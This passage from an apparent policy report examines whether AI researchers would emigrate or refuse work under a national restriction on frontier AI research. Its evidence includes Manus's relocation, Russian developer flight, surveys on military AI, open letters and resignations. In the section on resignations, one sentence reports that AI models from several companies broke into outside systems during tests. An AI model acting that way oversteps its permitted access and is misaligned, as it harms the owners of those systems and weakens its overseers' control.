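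Microsoft made the offer to 1,000 of its top engineers, and about a third accepted, according to a later Reuters report summarised in The Next Web's *Microsoft told Google it was overreacting in 2010*. That would be roughly 330 people, or about 250 if the original estimate of 700 to 800 offers was right. Some may have changed their minds before leaving. CTech reports that Microsoft would not discuss its internal deliberations with Reuters.

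A third is much higher than the 2.3% of Chinese-origin AI researchers who left American institutions in an ordinary year. Microsoft had removed most of the usual obstacles by offering to arrange visas and sparing its engineers the search for a new employer. It also chose whom to ask, and may have picked people it expected to agree.

Even so, about two-thirds stayed in China. They lost little by turning down the offer at the time, because their jobs there still existed. If a restriction had abolished those jobs, more of them would probably have gone. But a transfer from Beijing to Seattle may be more attractive to engineers than one from Seattle to Abu Dhabi.

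TechRepublic's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China* describes cuts to Microsoft's cloud business in China in 2026, at least the company's third downsizing there in two years. During an earlier round in October 2025, Microsoft offered some staff a move to Australia. If Microsoft published how many accepted, that figure would be a better guide than the 2024 offer to how staff would respond to a restriction, because some of them may have had to choose between moving and losing their jobs.

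### Manus and its move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that needs little supervision to carry out tasks such as screening job applications. Its developer started in Beijing in 2022. American rather than Chinese rules made Beijing a difficult base by restricting investment in Chinese AI companies and sales of advanced chips to China. A shortage of Nvidia chips had slowed the company's work, according to a source cited in *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

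In mid-2025, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and took just over 40 of its core technical staff. It laid off most of the others. UTS (2026), an account from the University of Technology Sydney, says that 40 of 120 employees moved, which is a third. But zhangxinyue's article could mean that 120 people were still in China after the transfer, in which case only a quarter moved (40 of 160).

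The company chose who would move, so neither figure shows what share of staff were willing to. Some of those it laid off might have gone to Singapore if asked. The share of staff who moved also understates how much of the work moved, since the company took the engineers it needed most and could hire replacements for the rest. A country could therefore keep three-quarters of a lab's staff and still lose most of the lab's research.

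Manus could move quickly because its team was small and the company had registered a Singapore business two years earlier. It also relied on models trained by other companies. A frontier lab would need far more computing power in its new country.

In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion and said that the start-up would close its operations in China. According to Gordon's *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far* (2026), Chinese officials reviewed the deal because Manus had relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026, they summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them and told them they could not leave China (Bloomberg, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026).

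The following month, China ordered Meta to undo the purchase, although Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team. Investors led by Tencent bought Manus back for $2 billion. Tencent became the largest shareholder, replacing the American fund Benchmark, according to Caixin Global's *Manus cuts ties with Meta as Tencent emerges as top backer* (2026).

The authorities did not force the company to return, but some of its growth is now in China. In October 2026, it raised more than $500 million and advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. By then officials had lifted travel restrictions on the founders, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The company still had more than 100 staff in Singapore in December and was developing a product for the Chinese market (Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026)).

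China therefore kept a great deal of influence over a company that had already left, mainly because its founders were Chinese citizens who returned when officials summoned them. Other entrepreneurs may have learned to leave earlier. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders could start their companies abroad, in which case a count of relocated companies would not include them.

### Chinese models trained in foreign data centres

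Large Chinese companies have responded to the American chip controls by renting advanced chips in other countries, without moving many people. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it home.

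The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training their latest models in Southeast Asia. The companies' thousands of engineers did not have to move there, because a data centre needs only a small local staff and researchers can control the training from their offices in China. By contrast, DeepSeek trained its models mainly in China, on chips it had bought before the controls tightened.

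This arrangement works because the controls apply to chips and leave Chinese engineers free to train models. If the United States instead restricted frontier research, someone in San Francisco who trained a model on servers in Malaysia could still be breaking the law. But if the law covered only data centres in the United States, companies could move the training abroad and keep almost all of their researchers at home, so migration data would not show that the research had moved.

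### Russian developers after February 2022

The departure of software developers from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine was much larger. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2023) tracked developers by the locations they listed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By November 2022, 11.1% of the Russian developers tracked had listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers in similar countries nearby. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is a rough estimate of the war's effect in its first nine months.

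The true effect could be larger, because 13.2% of the Russian developers had hidden or obscured their location, compared with 2.4% of developers elsewhere. If everyone in that extra 10.8% had also left, the war would have driven out about 19% of the Russian developers (8.3 + 10.8). But some of them probably stayed in Russia and wanted more privacy.

War and repression drove these departures, not a rule about software. Russia began conscripting reservists in September 2022, and sanctions made it hard for developers to work for foreign clients or receive payment from them. Leaving was also relatively easy, because Russians could enter Georgia and Armenia without a visa and many developers needed only a laptop to keep working. Wachs estimates that the arrivals almost doubled the number of developers in Georgia.

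AI researchers would probably be less likely to leave because of a restriction than developers were to leave Russia. A restriction would not put them in physical danger, and few of the countries they could reach without a visa have enough chips for frontier training. But most Russian developers could keep their jobs if they stayed, whereas a restriction might abolish the jobs of everyone who trains frontier models. The Russian figures are therefore not a safe upper limit on how many researchers would leave.

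Wachs also found that the developers who left had been more active and had worked with more people than those who stayed. As with Manus, the country's loss was probably larger than the share of people who left.

### Predictions that AI researchers would leave California

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, predicting that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm.

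Kwon gave no estimate of how many people would leave, and OpenAI had an interest in defeating the bill. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve little, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies later supported the bill, so at least some of the people Kwon expected to leave wanted the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody can test the prediction directly.

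SB 53, a milder California law, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. No frontier lab seems to have moved its researchers out of California because of it.

This is weak evidence that researchers would stay under a real restriction. SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so researchers can do almost the same work as before. A company that left the state would still be subject to the law unless it also stopped doing business there. The law has also been in force for less than a year, and companies can take much longer than that to relocate. The star scientists Moretti and Wilson studied also responded to tax changes only gradually.

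Kwon's prediction was also about people leaving California, not the United States. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Austin would fit it. A warning like this is relevant to the debate over a national restriction only if people would be willing to leave the country.

*Policy driven changes in animal research practices* reports a survey about animal research, with the Netherlands as its example. Most respondents said they would consider moving to another institute, state or country if their own country no longer allowed their research. This survey addresses a ban more directly than the surveys of AI researchers do.

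That answer is too broad to predict emigration. Someone who would only consider another institute in the same country could say yes, though that would not get around a national ban. The same article cites the 2012 survey of *Nature* readers, in which 93% saw an authoritarian political system and restricted freedom as a barrier to moving to a country. Many researchers who dislike a restriction at home might therefore refuse to follow the work to China or the United Arab Emirates.

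### Why departures are easier to find

Journalists report departures such as Pedersen's far more often than decisions to stay, so collected examples of researchers following restricted work tend to be cases in which many left. The cases with figures for actual moves or accepted offers fit this pattern.

| Case | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell scientists | A search of papers from the whole field | No clear rise in moves abroad |
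| Russian developers | A search of GitHub profiles | 11% moved, compared with 3% in similar countries |
| Microsoft staff in China | News of the company's offer | About a third accepted |
| Manus | News of the company's move | A quarter to a third moved |

The two cases that became known through the news have the highest shares, partly because an employer organised each move. But companies that considered moving and decided against it rarely announce it, so there are no similar figures for them.

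In an invented example, ten countries each restrict a field with 100 researchers. Thirty researchers leave each of two countries, and two leave each of the other eight. Reports on only the two large departures would suggest that 30% of researchers leave when a government restricts their field, but the true share is 7.6% ((2 × 30 + 8 × 2) ÷ 1,000).

Some departures go unrecorded, however. A start-up that registers in Singapore on its first day is never recorded as leaving China, and some of the Russians who removed their location from GitHub had probably emigrated. To measure the effect of its own restriction without either problem, a government could list everyone doing the work before it announces the rule and then trace all of them, as Sheehan and Zhuang traced their 100 researchers.

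## Evidence that researchers refuse work or leave over it

Some researchers might refuse to continue restricted work anywhere because they think nobody should do it. If enough of them refused, a restriction in one country could slow the research worldwide instead of just moving it abroad. Most evidence about refusal comes from military projects, where researchers had to decide how far to take their objections to an employer's plans.

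### Surveys about military work

The 2019 survey that asked conference authors where they might move also asked what work they would object to. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers. Each respondent was asked about two of three projects, chosen at random: algorithms for military logistics, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and lethal autonomous weapons, which can target and fire on their own once a person activates them. People who opposed researchers in their country working on a project then chose from a list the actions they would take if their own organisation took it on.

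| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |

These are shares of everyone who saw the project, including people who did not oppose it and so never got the question about actions.

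The survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in a single option, so the 31% doesn't show how many would actually leave. Of the 306 people asked about autonomous weapons, 178 strongly opposed the work, but only about 95 chose that option. Even if all 95 were strongly opposed, nearly half of the strong opponents did not say they would resign or threaten to.

About 80% of the respondents worked in academia, where few people would receive such an assignment. But researchers in industry opposed autonomous weapons about as strongly as academics did, and surveillance tools somewhat more strongly. Having few industry researchers in the sample therefore probably did not exaggerate the opposition, though those researchers might have been less willing to give up their much higher pay.

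Respondents with a Chinese first degree objected less than those with an American one. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), they averaged 0.2 for surveillance work, compared with −0.3 for the American group. Both groups opposed autonomous weapons, averaging −0.9 and −1.2 respectively. Only about 40 Chinese-educated people answered each question, so this is weak evidence that the researchers who could most easily continue frontier work in China would object to it less.

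*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a CSET survey of AI staff at American companies, conducted between March and May 2020. Of the roughly 4,000 people emailed, 160 responded. Among those who gave a view on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive and fewer than a quarter were negative.

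The survey also included an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project. For developing augmented reality headsets for American soldiers, the figure was 42%, or eight of only 19 people. Avoiding the project was the most common response to the battlefield contracts, and resigning or threatening to resign was among the rarest responses to any contract.

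A much larger share of respondents chose resignation in the 2019 survey, probably because researchers object more to a weapon that kills without human approval than to a headset. A later RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers suggests that this objection is widespread in the industry. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 71% of those engineers were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, close to the 74% of conference authors who opposed work on autonomous weapons. However, only about 1% of the people RAND contacted replied, and RAND asked what made them uncomfortable, not what work they would refuse.

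Some people avoid work they object to by never applying for it. When Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about the Defense Department had ever affected respondents' careers, the most common effects were on where they worked and which projects they chose. Counts of resignations miss people who never applied to a defence contractor because of such concerns. The same probably applies to frontier labs, since the people with the strongest objections to building frontier models may never have joined. That would leave the labs with staff who are less likely than other researchers to refuse work.

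### Views on limiting frontier research

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked frontier lab staff whether they would continue banned research abroad. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four used to.

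Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. Almost all preferred measures that would make the companies' work more visible, such as mandatory reporting. One lab researcher expected checking whether people obeyed a red line to be "a nightmare". Another thought a fixed threshold could do harm by banning future progress, and would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

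A researcher can therefore think frontier work is very dangerous and still think a legal limit on it is a mistake. Such a person might well follow the work abroad. The interviews can't show how common this combination of views is, because Field and colleagues recruited people who had already written or thought about the subject, partly through recommendations from other participants.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts on when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and an opinion about timing doesn't show whether someone would give up a job over it.

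Ethical objections also seem to stop fewer projects than public controversies suggest. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined two sets of AI systems. The first contained 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision to abandon 81 of them. The second came from a survey of practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and five they thought their organisation should have abandoned.

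| Reason for abandoning the system | Practitioners' cases, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Difficulties in development, such as poor data or performance | 14 |
| Lack of money, expertise or computing power | 9 |
| Organisational problems, such as changing priorities | 9 |
| Feedback from users, staff or others | 8 |
| Ethical concerns | 3 |
| Legal concerns | 1 |

The incident database collects controversies, so it contains many ethical ones. The practitioners' cases give a better idea of ordinary decisions inside organisations, but there were only 17, and most involved everyday products such as chatbots. In five of the cases, the organisation continued although the practitioner thought it should have stopped.

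Organisations also often return to systems they abandoned. Some found it cheaper or easier to buy what they had stopped building, and others continued elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued operating them in Pittsburgh.

### Letters and resignations

Far more AI company employees have signed letters than have resigned. Company headcounts include sales, legal and support staff, so the shares in the table are rough.

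| Action | People | Comparison group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Project Maven letter, 2018 | more than 3,000 | about 85,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet | about 4% |
| Resigned over Project Maven, 2018 | around 12 | about 85,000 employees of Alphabet | about 0.01% |
| Signed the letter on military AI, 2026 | hundreds | about 190,000 employees of Alphabet, plus OpenAI's staff | less than 1% |
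| Signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,386 | 20,900 technical staff at 10 AI companies | at most about 7% |

Google had an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse surveillance video. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Around a dozen resigned, according to OODA Loop, and Google decided not to renew the contract. One of those who left, an engineer in Ireland, later campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons.

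Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of the conference authors they surveyed supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. But far fewer people resigned than the survey would suggest. The surveillance project is the closest match to Maven, and 11% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over it. If Google had only 1,000 AI researchers at the time, that would be 110 people, about nine times the number who left. Some employees may have threatened to leave but stayed because the company gave in.

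Protests don't always succeed. In 2018, Microsoft employees also objected to their company's plan to bid for JEDI, a large Defense Department cloud computing contract. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in October 2019.

Military work became an issue again in 2026, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. Hundreds of their employees signed a joint letter accusing officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories saw that one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor takes the contract. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over its agreement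 with the Pentagon. She was a senior engineer but did not train frontier models.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, concerns frontier research more directly. It asks for tools to slow automated AI development. The number of signatories grew from 1,171 soon after publication to 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), and later to 1,386. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

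Signing the letter carried little risk for employees and did not require them to stop training models, so it was not an act of defiance. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that senior executives signed it too, and that it asks for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI published a statement that largely agreed with the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

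Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, starting at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". It isn't clear where he will work next.

Within days, the chief executives of several frontier companies called for a slowdown. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) credit both Coxon's post and those calls with a surge of public attention to AI risk. Coxon's resignation may not have caused the executives' calls, because the July letter was already public and AI models from several companies had recently broken into outside systems during tests.

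Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If he is right, worry alone doesn't make people leave, because the most worried group has stayed long enough to become senior. But both men work on making AI safer, which gives them a reason to stay that researchers who only make models more capable may lack.

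Some researchers who leave a lab over safety continue frontier work elsewhere. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety disagreements, and then built a competing frontier lab. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up frontier development when he left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and he now runs a forecasting group. Leike and the Anthropic founders objected to how OpenAI did frontier work, so some researchers with strong principles might also follow restricted work abroad if they trusted the lab there.

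### Supporting a slowdown that everyone joins

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort because countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among AI companies. The table gives invented values that a researcher might place on each outcome.

| | Other countries slow down | Other countries continue |
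|---|---|---|
| Home country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Home country continues | 3 | 2 |

This researcher prefers a slowdown everywhere (4) to a race (2), so they would sign the letter. But they prefer a race to a restriction in their home country alone (0), so they would oppose such a restriction. If the government imposed one anyway, the researcher might move abroad because the race was still going on. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, continuing while others slowed down would be worth more than 4, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement even after everyone had joined.

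Coxon described similar thinking at Anthropic, writing that its staff understand the risks but feel "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. This belief could lead staff to follow their own company abroad to keep a careful lab at the frontier. But it would give them little reason to join a foreign rival they considered careless.

In 2019, most researchers would have put Chinese companies in that category. Zhang and colleagues asked how far respondents trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Their regression results imply these averages for technology companies:

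| Country of first degree | Trust in Chinese companies | Trust in Western companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| China | 1.3 | 1.6 |

American-educated researchers hardly trusted Chinese companies, while Chinese-educated researchers trusted Chinese companies slightly more than American-educated researchers trusted Western ones. Refusals on principle would therefore probably be more common among researchers who were unlikely to move to China anyway.

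But distrust doesn't always stop people from taking a job. Respondents working in the United States gave Facebook a trust score of 0.56, about the same as Baidu (0.50) and Alibaba (0.67). Six years later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, recruited some of the world's most sought-after researchers to its Superintelligence Lab.

Resignations may also understate how many researchers would refuse to follow restricted work abroad. An employee who resigns over a project gives up a salary and perhaps a visa. After a restriction, the job would already be gone, and a researcher could refuse to continue the work by not applying to a foreign lab. An objection too mild to make someone resign might be enough to make them turn down an offer from abroad. These researchers would be hard to tell apart from those who stayed for their families.

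### Whether others would take their place

Refusals reduce the amount of research only if nobody else does the work. After the protest led Google to leave Project Maven, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies took its place, and the Defense Department still got its software. If American researchers refused to join a foreign frontier lab, the lab could likewise hire local graduates or people from other countries.

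The usual reply is that a few senior people are much harder to replace. In another invented example, a new lab abroad needs 100 engineers and four people who have led a very large training run. The world has 3,000 suitable engineers but only 20 such leaders. At first, 30% of each group would be willing to join. Then many decide the work is wrong, and the share falls to 10%.

The lab can still find its engineers, because 300 are willing to fill 100 posts. If the leaders decide independently, the chance that at least four of the 20 are willing is:

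P = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)], where P(k) = C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

Here p is the share who are willing, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. The chance falls from 89% to 13%, so the change in attitudes almost rules out one kind of hiring, though it makes no difference to the other.

Many leaders have worked together and would probably influence each other's decisions, so one respected person's public refusal could make it hard to recruit any of the others. The views of the senior people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may therefore matter more than the number of signatures.

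Google's experience in 2018 also supports this reply. In June, Bloomberg reported that a group of influential engineers in the company's cloud division had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature. The group delayed the work without resigning, whereas Google could easily have replaced a dozen ordinary employees. But Google's competitors already had similar technology, so the refusal hurt Google more than the military.

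Whether a foreign lab could replace senior researchers depends on the country. China has its own senior researchers, such as those who built DeepSeek's models, so refusals by researchers in California would have little effect on Chinese labs. A new lab in a country without experienced teams would depend much more on the people who refused.

AI may also make researchers easier to replace. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. A foreign lab with good AI systems might therefore need far fewer engineers than labs have needed so far. Senior people could remain important for longer. In the 2025 interviews, 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Field and colleagues also heard from participants who feared that researchers would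 become irrelevant altogether, in which case refusing to do the work would no longer slow it down.

### How a law could change researchers' views

Most of this evidence comes from places where frontier research was legal. A ban might change what researchers consider acceptable. Those who already had doubts could stop without feeling that they were letting a nearby competitor get ahead. Continuing the work abroad might also start to look like evading the law, and researchers who did so could lose the respect of former colleagues.

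There is a little evidence that official standards affect researchers' attitudes. In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI. Aiken and colleagues described them to 72 AI professionals and asked whether the principles changed their willingness to work on the department's projects. Over half said no, but almost all the others said they had become more willing. Two-thirds had never heard of the principles before the survey, so their answers were first reactions and may not have lasted. The principles also made an existing kind of work more acceptable, whereas a ban would have to make researchers reject work that many of them enjoy and are proud of.

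But researchers who thought a law's threshold was badly chosen might feel no duty to respect it abroad, and might leave partly in protest. Their response could depend heavily on who made the rule. In the 2019 survey, respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the American government at an average of 1.1 out of 3, compared with 1.8 for the United Nations and 1.9 for the European Union. A restriction that several countries agreed on might therefore persuade more researchers to stop than one that the United States imposed alone, and it would leave fewer places to continue the work.
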